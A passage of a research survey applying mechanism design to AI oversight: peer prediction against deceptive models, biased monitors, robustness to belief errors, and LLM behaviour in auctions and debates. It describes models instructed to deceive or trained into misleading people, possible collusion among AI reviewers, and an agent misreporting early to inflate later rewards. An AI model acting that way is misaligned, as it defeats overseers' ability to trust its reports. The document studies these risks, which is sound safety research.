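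The experiments used far smaller groups. In the main training test, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used an expert with only 135 million parameters to score answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was instructed to deceive. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones restored most of the lost accuracy. Using a language model directly as a judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

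Peer prediction also did better than a judge at recognising deception by much stronger models. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot work out the answer for itself and so depends heavily on the source, which helps it a great deal if honest and harms it a great deal if deceptive. If they are right, peer prediction could become more useful as AI systems outgrow their overseers.

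But the results varied widely. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered the same questions, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of them, depending on which models served as participants and expert. Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics, barely in the humanities, and negatively in general knowledge. An overseer would need some questions with known answers to test whether a particular expert works, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

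Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceivers among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers generally kept their advantage, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. In that setting, they also compared each participant's score with what it would have earned by switching between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. Honesty scored better overall in every mix of honest and deceptive participants. This comparison is relevant to a model choosing its own best reply. Training that rewards the highest-scoring answers depends on the first comparison, so it could reinforce deception if most participants already deceive.

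In most of these tests, the deceptive participants had been instructed to deceive. Qiu and colleagues found similar patterns with a model that had learned from ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people, but it had not learned to game the peer-prediction score. The training test also used a fixed set of answers, so the model had little chance to discover new ways of raising its score. The experiments are good evidence that the score can separate honest from deceptive answers. They don't show that several models would end up answering honestly if they all learned to maximise their scores, and Qiu and colleagues name collusion as an open problem.

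### Two agents with opposite biases

An overseer can also use what agents know about each other's aims. In another example from Bergemann and colleagues, two agents observe the state θ and each choose an action. The human wants both actions to equal θ, but the agents prefer θ + b₁ and θ + b₂. The overseer knows only that the pair of biases (b₁, b₂) lies on a particular downward-sloping curve through the origin. The biases therefore point in opposite directions, and each agent can infer the other's bias from its own.

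In the simplest case, where b₂ = −b₁, their scheme amounts to charging each agent

½(1/η − 1)(a₁ − a₂)²,

where a₁ and a₂ are the actions and η is a small number that the overseer chooses. The only Nash equilibrium has each agent missing θ by η times its bias. With biases of 0.2 and −0.2 and η = 0.1, the errors shrink from 0.2 to 0.02.

This scheme works better than peer scoring when the agents cannot predict each other, at least in this simple case. If an agent expects the other's action to be higher by some amount, it raises its own by (1 − η)/(1 + η) times as much. Because that ratio is below 1, repeated deletion leads to the equilibrium if the possible actions are bounded. But shrinking the range of possible actions to a twentieth of its original size takes about 15 rounds when η = 0.1, and about 150 when η = 0.01. To get smaller errors in equilibrium, the overseer has to rely on much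 longer chains of reasoning.

The scheme also depends on the agents having opposed biases. If both had a bias of 0.2, they would agree on θ + 0.2, face no charge and leave the human with the full error.

### A monitor with its own bias

Many oversight proposals use a weak, trusted AI system to monitor a stronger one. Bergemann and colleagues ask what happens if the monitor is biased too. Their monitor cannot do the task and does not see the state θ, but it can observe the actor's bias b, perhaps by reading the actor's written reasoning. The human prefers the action θ, the actor prefers θ + b, and the monitor, whose own bias is w, prefers θ + w. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action it prefers.

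Giving the monitor more power does not always help the human. With w = 0.1 and θ equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these average losses for the human:

| What the monitor can do | Unbiased actor | Actor with bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the actor or impose a fixed action | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose which actions to permit | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose any reward schedule | 0.010 | 0.010 |

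A monitor that can choose any reward schedule makes the actor choose θ + w. This is a large improvement if the actor is badly biased, but it introduces an error if the actor has no bias.

Bergemann and colleagues then show that the human can do better by letting the monitor choose only from a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias b̂ that the actor might have. For actions between 0 and 1, the schedule gives a reward of −2b̂a for action a, which cancels a bias of b̂. If the monitor picks the schedule for the actor's true bias, the actor chooses θ.

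With only these rewards, a monitor with w = 0.1 would understate the actor's bias by 0.1, because it wants the actor to keep a bias of 0.1. To prevent this, the menu also allows two extreme actions, ā and 1 − ā. Their rewards lead the actor to take ā only when its preferred action, after the correction, is above 1, and 1 − ā only when it is below 0. If the monitor chooses the schedule honestly, the actor takes neither. But if the monitor understates the bias by δ, the actor takes ā whenever θ is above 1 − δ.

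Suppose ā is 1.8. An honest monitor with w = 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. If it understates the actor's bias by 0.1, it gets exactly the action it wants 90% of the time, but the actor jumps to 1.8 in the other 10%, and the monitor's average loss rises to about 0.056. The honest choice is therefore better for the monitor. More generally, if the overseer knows that the monitor's bias is at most w̄ in either direction, it is enough to set

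ā > 1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄).

An ā of 1.8 covers any bias up to about 0.178. If the bias is within this bound, the monitor has a unique best schedule, and the actor's best reply to that schedule is the action the human wants.

This guarantee makes much weaker assumptions about the systems' beliefs than peer scoring does. The actor only has to respond to the rewards it is offered, and the monitor only has to expect that it will. Neither needs to guess what the other believes, and there is no second equilibrium they could reach instead.

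It does require the monitor to be accurate, however. The paper assumes that the monitor observes b exactly. If it honestly tries to report b but understates it by δ, the human's expected loss is

(1 − δ)δ² + [(ā − 1 + δ)³ − (ā − 1)³]/3.

With ā = 1.8 and δ = 0.05, this loss is about 0.036. With an unmonitored actor whose bias is 0.1, the human would lose only 0.01. Although the scheme is robust to the monitor's aims, any error by the monitor above about 0.015 makes the human worse off than leaving such an actor unmonitored. Overstating the bias does the same damage as understating it, but through the other extreme action.

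The extreme actions cause nearly all of this loss. If the monitor could correct the actor's bias without them, an error of 0.05 would cause a loss of only 0.0025. They also force the overseer to accept a larger loss from errors in exchange for protection against a larger monitor bias. Allowing for a monitor bias of up to 0.5 requires an ā of about 2.62, and the loss from the same error of 0.05 is then about 0.14.

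Misjudging the actor also increases the human's loss. Suppose a monitor with w = 0.1 wrongly thinks that the actor would never take an extreme action. It understates the actor's bias by 0.1, the actor sometimes jumps to 1.8, and the human's loss is about 0.081. If the same monitor had been allowed to choose any rewards, the loss would have been 0.01.

A coarser menu can make some of the monitor's errors harmless. If the overseer believes that the actor's bias is either 0 or 0.3, the menu has only two schedules, and a monitor that reads a bias of 0.3 as 0.25 will still pick the right one. But if the bias is actually 0.25, even a monitor that reads it correctly will pick the schedule for 0.3, and the human again loses about 0.036.

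## How much do small errors or partial knowledge about beliefs matter?

Peer scoring works only if the overseer knows what every type believes about the others, while Bergemann and Morris's robust mechanisms assume the overseer knows nothing about these beliefs. Most overseers have a rough model of what the AI systems believe, and it is probably slightly wrong. Whether a slight error matters depends on the kind of error.

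### Almost common knowledge

Suppose two reviewers each decide whether to object to the release of a program, and an objection succeeds only if both object. If the program is faulty, a reviewer gets 0.4 for objecting together with the other, −0.6 for objecting alone, and 0 for staying silent. Objecting is then the best choice if the other reviewer objects with probability above 0.6. If the program is sound, objecting is a mistake whatever the other does. When it is common knowledge that the program is faulty, both objecting and both staying silent are equilibria.

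*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how much can change when the players have slightly less than common knowledge. The numbers here follow a version in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz). The program is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and only reviewer A learns which. If it is faulty, A's computer automatically sends a message to B, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one-in-two chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss.

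If B receives nothing, the program is sound with probability 2/3, so B stays silent. If A knows that the program is faulty but receives no confirmation, either A's message was lost (probability 1/2) or B's confirmation was (probability 1/4). A therefore believes with probability 2/3 that B heard nothing and will stay silent, so A stays silent too. The same reasoning applies at every later stage, so neither reviewer objects even after a hundred messages, when both know about the fault, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of layers.

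A more reliable channel does not help. Even if only 1% of messages get lost, a reviewer who is waiting for a reply thinks there is a 1/1.99, or 50.3%, chance that its own last message got lost. It therefore expects the other reviewer to object with probability at most 49.7%, which is still below 60%.

Weinstein and Yildiz also reverse the example. The program might now have a fault so serious that a reviewer gains from objecting even alone, whereas before it might have been sound. The computers exchange messages only if the fault is ordinary. With messages lost half the time, each reviewer now thinks with probability at least 2/3 that the other will object, and both always object. So two reviewers who know about an ordinary fault, and share a hundred layers of knowledge about it, might be certain to object or certain to stay silent, depending on their beliefs at layers that no overseer could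 observe.

### The general theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz proved in 2007 that the same thing happens in any finite game that meets a *richness condition*: for every action, some possible payoffs make it strictly dominant. If an action is rationalizable for a player's type in a finite type space, then for every number k there is another type, with almost the same first k layers of beliefs, for which that action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one after any small enough further change.

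The proof builds these types one layer of beliefs at a time. By the richness condition, each action of player j is dominant for some type of j. Suppose action a is player i's only best reply to a belief that assigns certain probabilities to combinations of payoffs and j's actions. The proof constructs a new type of i by replacing each of j's actions in that belief with a type of j for which the action is dominant, keeping the probabilities the same. The new type has the same beliefs about payoffs, but it knows what each type of j will do, so it has to choose a. Each repetition of this step preserves one more layer of beliefs.

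This limits what an overseer can gain from assuming equilibrium, or any stricter solution concept. If the overseer might be wrong about beliefs at high layers, it can safely predict only what holds for all rationalizable play. In the two-step debate where debater B could check both steps or take a shortcut, every Nash equilibrium gave the right verdict, but the shortcut was rationalizable. Under the richness condition, the shortcut is B's only rationalizable strategy in some almost indistinguishable situation. If a player has only one rationalizable action to begin with, small errors about beliefs don't change which action that is.

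Penta (2013) objects that richness in effect drops every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs, which in many settings makes the test harder than necessary. Richness is especially odd when a designer chooses the game, because it supposes that a player might want to send one particular message regardless of the outcome, even though messages have no value in themselves. This may be less odd for AI systems, since training could leave a system with a habit of filing "sound" regardless of what the filing achieves. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, works out when a similar theorem holds for games in which players move in turn, as debaters do.

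### Mechanisms that rely on empty threats or challenges

Even if players don't care which messages they send, small errors can make mechanisms fail that work when everyone knows the state. Chung and Ely (2002), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, give an example with two players and three outcomes that can be read as a dispute over a program. The overseer wants to repair the program if it is faulty and release it if it is sound. A developer always prefers release to repair and repair to scrapping. A reviewer always likes repair best, but likes release least if the program is faulty and scrapping least if it is sound.

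The developer either accepts a repair or refers the program to the reviewer, who has committed in advance to either scrap or release any program the developer refers. If the program is faulty, the reviewer chooses "scrap" and the developer accepts a repair. If it is sound, the reviewer should choose "release" and the developer should refer it. But there is a second Nash equilibrium when the program is sound, in which the reviewer chooses "scrap", the developer accepts a repair, and the reviewer gets its favourite outcome without scrapping the program.

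If both players know that the program is sound, the threat is weakly dominated, because releasing a sound program is better for the reviewer whenever the choice affects the outcome. An overseer could therefore assume that a cautious reviewer would never threaten to scrap the program. But if the reviewer has any doubt, however small, about whether the program is sound, the threat is no longer dominated. The developer might refer only faulty programs, in which case "scrap" is the right choice for any program that reaches the reviewer. The bad equilibrium is then possible again.

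Almost any social choice function is implementable if players know the state and avoid weakly dominated strategies. Chung and Ely prove that when preferences are strict, only Maskin monotonic functions remain implementable once players have arbitrarily small doubts about the state, whatever mechanism is used. The problem is much less serious if each player is sure of its own preferences and doubts only the others'. That exception would cover a reviewer with a private stake, but not one that cares about the program's quality and is slightly unsure of it.

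Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, found the same weakness in mechanisms that let one player challenge another. In their example, a buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, and the buyer should pay exactly what it is worth. John Moore and Rafael Repullo had proposed mechanisms of the following kind:

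1. The buyer announces "high" and pays 14, or announces "low" and pays 10 unless the seller challenges.
2. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may buy the good for 6.
3. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the fine as well as the 6. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

After a challenge, a buyer who values the good at 14 accepts the offer, because accepting is worth 14 − 6 = 8 and the coin toss is worth only 7. A buyer who values it at 10 refuses, because accepting is worth 4 and the coin toss is worth 5. The seller therefore gains by challenging a lie and loses by challenging the truth. A buyer who lies about a good worth 14 gets 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, while an honest buyer gets 0, so honesty is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

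Now suppose that each player sees only a signal of the good's quality. If the good is worth 14, the seller's signal is wrong about 1% of the time and the buyer's about 0.01% of the time. If the seller expects the buyer to be honest, sees a high signal and hears the buyer say "low", it should conclude that its own signal was wrong. If both qualities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the good is worth 10 is now 99.5%, so the seller does not challenge. A buyer who foresees this will lie and pay 10 for a good worth 14. Aghion and colleagues show that no equilibrium is even approximately honest, however small the errors.

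With a slightly different pattern of errors, there is also an equilibrium where the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would infer that the seller had seen a low signal, and would refuse the offer. Aghion and colleagues prove that every finite sequential mechanism has a similar problem if it implements a rule that is not Maskin monotonic. This is a concern for an overseer who relies on a weak critic to challenge a stronger system, because a critic that expects the better-informed system to be honest has good reason to doubt itself when they disagree.

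Laboratory experiments suggest that people also depart from these equilibria for other reasons. Aghion, Fehr, Holden and Wilkening (2018) tested a mechanism of this kind with people playing buyers and sellers. Many buyers lied even when both sides knew the good's exact value, because they doubted that the seller would respond rationally. Slight uncertainty about the value made lying more common and more persistent. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found that the large fines led people to retaliate against justified challenges, and that a mechanism designed to account for this produced much more honesty.

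### What survives every small error?

An overseer might settle for partial implementation, but ask that the good equilibrium survive small errors in its model. *Continuous Implementation* (Oury and Tercieux, 2012) formalises this by requiring an equilibrium that gives the right outcome for the types in the overseer's model and nearly the right outcome for all types close to them, with closeness defined as in Weinstein and Yildiz. This seemingly modest requirement is closely connected to full implementation in rationalizable strategies.

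If a finite mechanism gives the right outcome whenever players send rationalizable messages, it also does so for nearby types, because types that are close enough have no additional rationalizable messages. Conversely, if some type in the model has a rationalizable message that leads to a wrong outcome, a chain like the one in the electronic mail game may lead to a nearby type that has to send it. Oury (2015) showed in *Continuous implementation with local payoff uncertainty* that, for finite mechanisms, getting the right outcome under all rationalizable messages is equivalent to getting it for nearby types as well, if the overseer is also slightly unsure of the players' payoffs.

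The effect of small errors depends largely on which beliefs the overseer might have wrong. In *Continuous implementation with direct revelation mechanisms*, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2022) study mechanisms in which players only report their types, and compare two definitions of a type being "close" to the overseer's model. If close types need to agree with the model only on the first several layers of beliefs, honest reporting is robust only if it is each player's unique rationalizable strategy. If they must approximately agree on all layers at once, honesty only needs to be a strict equilibrium, in which any player who lies does strictly worse.

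For example, honesty is a strict equilibrium under the rule that pays two reviewers to agree. This equilibrium survives if both reviewers are almost sure that neither has a stake, almost sure that the other is almost sure, and so on without end. It may not survive if their confidence fails at the hundredth layer.

In *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design*, de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2021) consider players who reason only a limited number of steps, each assuming that the others reason one step less. For such players, robustness to small modelling errors requires almost no extra conditions, and they attribute the difficulty in Oury and Tercieux's result to the use of equilibrium. If AI systems reason only a few steps ahead, an overseer may therefore need to worry less about distant layers of belief, such as the hundredth, but it then has to know where their reasoning starts.

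A mechanism that relies on equilibrium can still be robust to small errors in information. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues designed one for players who know the state. It has no bad equilibria, even when players randomise. Its payments can be as small as the designer likes, and nobody pays them in equilibrium.

### Errors that are rarely present

The nearby types in these results may be extremely improbable. Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*, use a weaker requirement. The overseer's model is right with probability close to 1 before anyone learns anything, and when it is wrong, the players' preferences and costs can be anything. The mechanism only has to give the right outcome with probability close to 1. Pei and Strulovici prove that two players are then enough to approximately implement any social choice function, even if finding out the state is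 costly.

The agreement rule does not achieve this. Pei and Strulovici's example is about investigators who report on a defendant, but it also applies to reviewers of a program. Suppose reviewer A has a large stake in passing the program in circumstance 0, which has probability 1%. In circumstances 1, 2, 3 and so on, neither reviewer has a stake, and each circumstance is 1% less likely than the one before. A recognises circumstance 0, but cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. B cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on.

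A files "sound" in circumstance 0. In circumstances 0 and 1, B thinks there is a 50.3% chance that A has a stake, so B also files "sound". In circumstances 1 and 2, A thinks B is slightly more likely than not to file "sound", so A does too. The same reasoning repeats for every later circumstance, so in the only equilibrium both reviewers always file "sound", even though A has a stake only 1% of the time.

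Pei and Strulovici make two changes. The overseer rejects the program only if both reviewers file "faulty", and it pays them more for agreeing on "faulty" than for agreeing on "sound". Suppose it pays twice as much and reading costs almost nothing. A reviewer who has found a fault will now hide it only if it thinks the other is more than twice as likely to file "sound" as "faulty". For the chain to continue, each circumstance must therefore be less than half as likely as the one before. All the affected circumstances together then have a probability below

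1% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2%.

A single reviewer that benefits from rejection cannot get a sound program rejected, and it would lose its payment by trying.

The remaining case is a reviewer who wants the program rejected and finds reading the report very burdensome. It might file "faulty" without reading it and start a chain in the other direction. Pei and Strulovici therefore add a third message, which counts as "faulty" for the verdict but earns a slightly lower payment, given when the other reviewer files "sound" or the same third message. If most programs are sound, a reviewer who has not read the report does better with the third message than with "faulty", so the other reviewer still has a reason to be honest.

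The same mechanism can succeed under one meaning of "small" and fail under the other. Suppose circumstance 0 again has probability 1%, but each later circumstance is only a third as likely as the one before. In the remaining 98.5% of cases, it is common knowledge that neither reviewer has a stake. Even with double pay for "faulty", the chain now runs through every numbered circumstance. In circumstance 100, both reviewers know that neither has a stake, and know that they know it, for nearly a hundred layers, yet they still file "sound". Oury and Tercieux would count this as a failure because the reviewers' types in that circumstance are very close to the types in the model, while Pei and Strulovici would count it as a success because the verdict is right at least 98.5% of the time.

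The right meaning for an overseer depends on where its uncertainty comes from. Weinstein and Yildiz accept the approach based on prior probability when chance determines the players' information at an earlier stage, but they think many situations have no such stage. Training AI systems might count as such a stage if an overseer could estimate how often it produces unusual preferences. But if every reviewer is a copy of one model, chance operates only once, so a 1% risk of a hidden stake would mean a 1% risk that all the verdicts are unreliable.

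Pei and Strulovici also achieve only partial implementation, and they assume that the players share a prior. If the reviewers care only about their pay and reading takes effort, every mechanism of this kind has another equilibrium in which nobody reads. The overseer cannot avoid this with an audit, because payments in the model do not depend on the true state.

### Knowing an average

Ollár and Penta (2014), in *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions*, take up the case where the overseer knows some facts about the players' beliefs but not the rest. They want every rationalizable strategy to lead to the right outcome, for all beliefs consistent with those facts. Their method starts with payments that make honesty ex post incentive compatible and then adds two terms:

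payment to i = original payment + compensation for the effect of others' reports on i's incentives − the compensation that i expects, given its type.

The compensation stops the others' reports from influencing i's best reply. The final term removes any reason to misreport to get more compensation. To calculate that term, the overseer often needs only a summary of the players' beliefs, such as an average, which it could estimate from past data.

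The public good from earlier shows how this works (the calculation applies Ollár and Penta's method and is not taken from their paper). Each unit is worth θ₁ + γθ₂ to player 1, and the original charge was (1 + γ)(γr₁r₂ + r₁²/2), where r₁ and r₂ are the reports. Suppose the overseer knows that each player, whatever its own type, expects the other's type to be μ on average. The method then amounts to replacing player 2's report in the charge with this average:

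(1 + γ)(γμr₁ + r₁²/2).

Player 1's best reply was θ₁ + γ(θ₂ − r₂), which depended on how player 2 might misreport. It is now

r₁ = θ₁ + γ(E₁[θ₂] − μ),

where E₁[θ₂] is what player 1 expects player 2's type to be. Since that equals μ, player 1 reports the truth whatever it thinks player 2 will report. The first round of deletion leaves only honesty, and γ can be as large as we like. With more players, the overseer replaces each of the other reports with μ in the same way.

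If the overseer knows nothing about beliefs, three players with γ = 0.6 fail the contraction property and no mechanism works, because low types might expect the others' types to be high and high types might expect them to be low. An overseer who knows that all types expect the same average can rule those beliefs out. It doesn't need to know anything else about the distribution, or what the players believe about one another's beliefs.

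A small error in the average the overseer uses distorts reports only slightly. If the three players expect the others' types to average 0.55 and the overseer uses 0.5, each overstates its type by 0.6 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.06. The error does not grow from one round of reasoning to the next, because no player's report depends on what it expects the others to report.

However, honesty is no longer ex post incentive compatible. With two players, γ = 0.6 and μ = 0.5, a player who learns that the other's type is 0.8 will overstate its own by 0.18. The overseer gains protection against unexpected behaviour but loses protection against players unexpectedly knowing each other's types, which could be a poor exchange if AI reviewers can read each other's working notes.

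### Does it help if the players predict badly?

*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2023) shows that an overseer can rarely exploit players' wrong predictions about each other, even though a player that misjudges the others may fail to notice a profitable lie. The paper considers an overseer who knows the players' payoffs and their beliefs about each other's types, but not what they expect each other to do.

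A rule is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if honesty is best for each player on average, given its beliefs about the others' types and provided that they are honest. Rubbini proves that full implementation of a social choice function still requires this property under a broad class of solution concepts, including rationalizability and models of limited reasoning. Under full implementation, all behavior that the solution concept allows produces the outcome that the rule prescribes. A player can therefore get the outcome meant for another type by acting as that type would, whichever of these behaviors it expects, and it will do so if it prefers that outcome.

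Rubbini identifies exceptions, such as *cursed equilibrium*, where a player may not realise that it could gain by imitating another type. An overseer could then implement some rules that it otherwise could not, but the guarantee would last only until the AI systems noticed the possible gain. The overseer can implement more rules when it accepts several outcomes, because different types can then expect different ones.

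### Learning beliefs over time

An overseer who uses the same AI systems repeatedly can try to learn what they believe. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who gives a group of agents a long series of tasks, such as labelling images, and never or almost never finds out the right answers. Each agent can make the effort to examine the task or report a random label without looking. The principal wants honest work at the lowest price, but at first doesn't know how the agents' observations are related, and so doesn't know what an agent who sees one label should expect the others to see.

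The mechanism keeps a set of distributions that fit the reports so far. In each round, it chooses the smallest rewards that would make honesty each agent's best choice under every distribution in the set. The set is large at first, so the rewards must be large too, but both shrink as reports accumulate. With high probability, honesty remains each agent's best choice throughout, provided that the others are honest.

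With N agents and T rounds, the total cost above what a fully informed principal would pay grows roughly in proportion to N√T. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 therefore multiplies this extra cost by about ten, while the extra cost per round falls to about a tenth of what it was. Han and colleagues prove that no mechanism of this kind can do substantially better in the worst case.

The principal needs the safety margin from the first round. If early rewards made lying worthwhile, the principal would learn from false reports and base later rewards on them. As with peer prediction, the principal also needs some known answers to detect when all the agents reverse their reports.

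Two of the assumptions are also doubtful for AI systems. The first is that the agents' skills stay the same. Further training would change those skills and make old data misleading. The second is that the agents care only about the current round. An agent that looked further ahead could misreport in early rounds to make honesty seem to require larger rewards than it does, then collect those larger rewards later.

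## What do AI systems believe about one another, and do they play as the theory assumes?

An audit with a large enough reward works if each reviewer can recognise its own best choice. A rule that needs several rounds of deletion also requires each reviewer to expect the others to be rational. A rule that relies on equilibrium requires each reviewer to predict correctly what the others will do. Most of the evidence on whether language models meet these conditions comes from auctions and other simple games, not from oversight schemes.

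### How sure are debaters of winning?

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) paired ten language models in 60 debates on policy questions. After each of its three speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. Each debate has one winner, so accurate estimates would average 50. In three further sets of 60 debates, each model debated a copy of itself.

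| Debaters | Average after first speech | Average after last speech | Debates where both ended above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies that see each other's numbers | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |
| Copies whose prompt puts the odds at exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |

In all four versions, the models became more confident after reading their opponents' arguments. When models debated copies of themselves, one DeepSeek model started with an average confidence of 77, another with 55, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with 43. Human college debaters in an earlier study averaged 65, but differed from one another much more than the models did.

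Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have a chance above 75%. Both estimates can't be right, but two debaters can reasonably hold them if each has information that the other lacks. Here, each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's. If debaters share a prior and update correctly, though, there is a limit on how often this can happen (the calculation is not in the paper). Let q be the share of debates in which both sides are at least 75% sure. The number of sure debaters per debate then averages at most 1 + q. At most a quarter of sure debaters lose, and every debate with two of them produces one such loser. So

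q ≤ (1 + q)/4, which means q ≤ 1/3.

Debates between different models far exceeded this limit. Debates between copies came close to it, but their average of 75 is still inconsistent with accurate estimates. A common prior made robust implementation much easier in the public good example, but these debate results are a reason not to count on one.

Stated confidence is weaker evidence about belief in the theory's sense, meaning whatever probabilities would make a player's choices best replies. The prompt asked the models to think of their numbers as dollar bets. A bettor who is offered even money and sees a 60% chance of winning maximises expected winnings by staking everything, so a high number need not mean a high probability. The numbers also depended heavily on wording, since telling the models their odds lowered the starting average from 64 to 50.

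A better test would give debaters a choice whose payoff depends on their chances of being right. In the two-step debate, for example, a critic took the shortcut only if it was more than 85% sure where the flaw was. A model's confidence about winning doesn't show whether it would be that sure. The models tested, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones, which may be better or worse calibrated.

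### Do models choose dominant strategies?

A model's wrong beliefs about its opponents do no harm if it has a dominant strategy and uses it. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is dominant. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, gave each language model a private value between $0 and $49 and had the models bid against each other in groups of three. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $0.50 below its value, Gemini 2.0 Flash $1.60, GPT-4o $3.30 and Gemma 3 27B $5.30.

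The models wrote short plans before bidding, most commonly to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o planned to bid low about equally often whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

Not all of these bids are mistakes by the standard of rationalizability. In one auction, GPT-4o had a value of $34 and bid $33.90. That bid does worse than $34 only if the highest rival bid falls within the ten-cent gap, so it is a best reply to any belief that rules this out. Truthful bidding is only weakly dominant in this auction, whereas honesty is strictly dominant under an audit with a large enough reward. A model that bids slightly low in an auction might therefore still be honest as a reviewer.

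Newer models make almost no errors in the standard auction. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid within three cents of their values on average. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the rules, without changing them, to say that a bidder's "price to win" would be the highest bid placed by any other player. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24, while the GPT-5 models were unaffected. In many of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook the auction for a first-price one and correctly derived the equilibrium for that format, which with three bidders is to bid two thirds of one's value. So even when an overseer makes honesty a dominant strategy, a model that misreads the rules may still report falsely.

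Thinking about opponents can also make play worse when a dominant strategy makes such thinking unnecessary. Asking the four older models what they expected other bidders to do raised their average error from $3.16 to $3.93. Telling them instead that the bidders' rationality was common knowledge, and asking whether there was a strategy that all rational bidders would converge on, lowered it to $2.13. Neither effect was statistically significant in a stricter test that treated each model as a single observation. In a separate task where students rank schools and truthful ranking is dominant, asking models what others expected of them raised Gemma's error rate from 2.6% to 14.3%.

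A reminder that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays, also lowered the older models' average error from $3.20 to $1.95. An ascending auction, where each bidder decides whether to stay in as the price rises, reduced Gemma's average shortfall from $5.30 to $0.30. Economists call this format *obviously strategy-proof*, which means that at any point where a player might depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of continuing with it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

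The audited two-reviewer game comes close to this standard. If reviewers average over the chance of an audit, an honest filing earns at least sR whatever the other reviewer does, and a false one earns at most 1. When sR exceeds 1, a reviewer can see that honesty is better without considering the other reviewer's choices one by one.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared five models with people in seven kinds of auction. Like people, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash made larger errors in first-price auctions, where the best bid depends on what others do, than in second-price auctions. GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly the equilibrium amount when values were private. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) also reports that truthful bidding in auctions with a dominant strategy depends on the model.

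### How many steps ahead do models reason?

In the guessing game, a common test of strategic reasoning, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so no player has a reason to guess higher. If nobody does, no player has a reason to guess above 44.4, and so on until only 0 is left.

Researchers often describe players by their *level*. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the others, a level-1 player chooses a best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best reply to level 1, and so on. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, cite a 2024 study of guessing games that placed reasoning models near level 3 and people below level 2. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026)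 found that smaller models guessed poorly in a guessing game because their stated beliefs, goals and intentions were inconsistent.

Models may have learned well-known games from their training data, so Zhang and Sarkar built one new game and altered three old ones. In one of these four games, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player who names exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who names exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level 0 player names 70, a level 1 player 68, a level 2 player 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. Because each level names a different number, the researchers can infer a player's level from its choice.

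When the prompt described the opponent's level, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the right number in this game about 90% of the time, for levels up to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right number 49% of the time and was within one level 99% of the time. It worked out nearly every best reply correctly but often stopped one step too early.

In a second condition, the models saw 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to work out its level themselves. Even when those choices contained relatively little noise, accuracy depended heavily on the game:

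| Game | Exactly right when told the opponent's level | Exactly right when shown past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction where every bidder pays | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Most of these models could work out a best reply to a belief stated in the prompt, but in two of the four games they rarely chose correctly when they had to form the belief from evidence. An AI reviewer or debater usually has to form its belief from evidence too, because no prompt can reliably describe how its opponent reasons.

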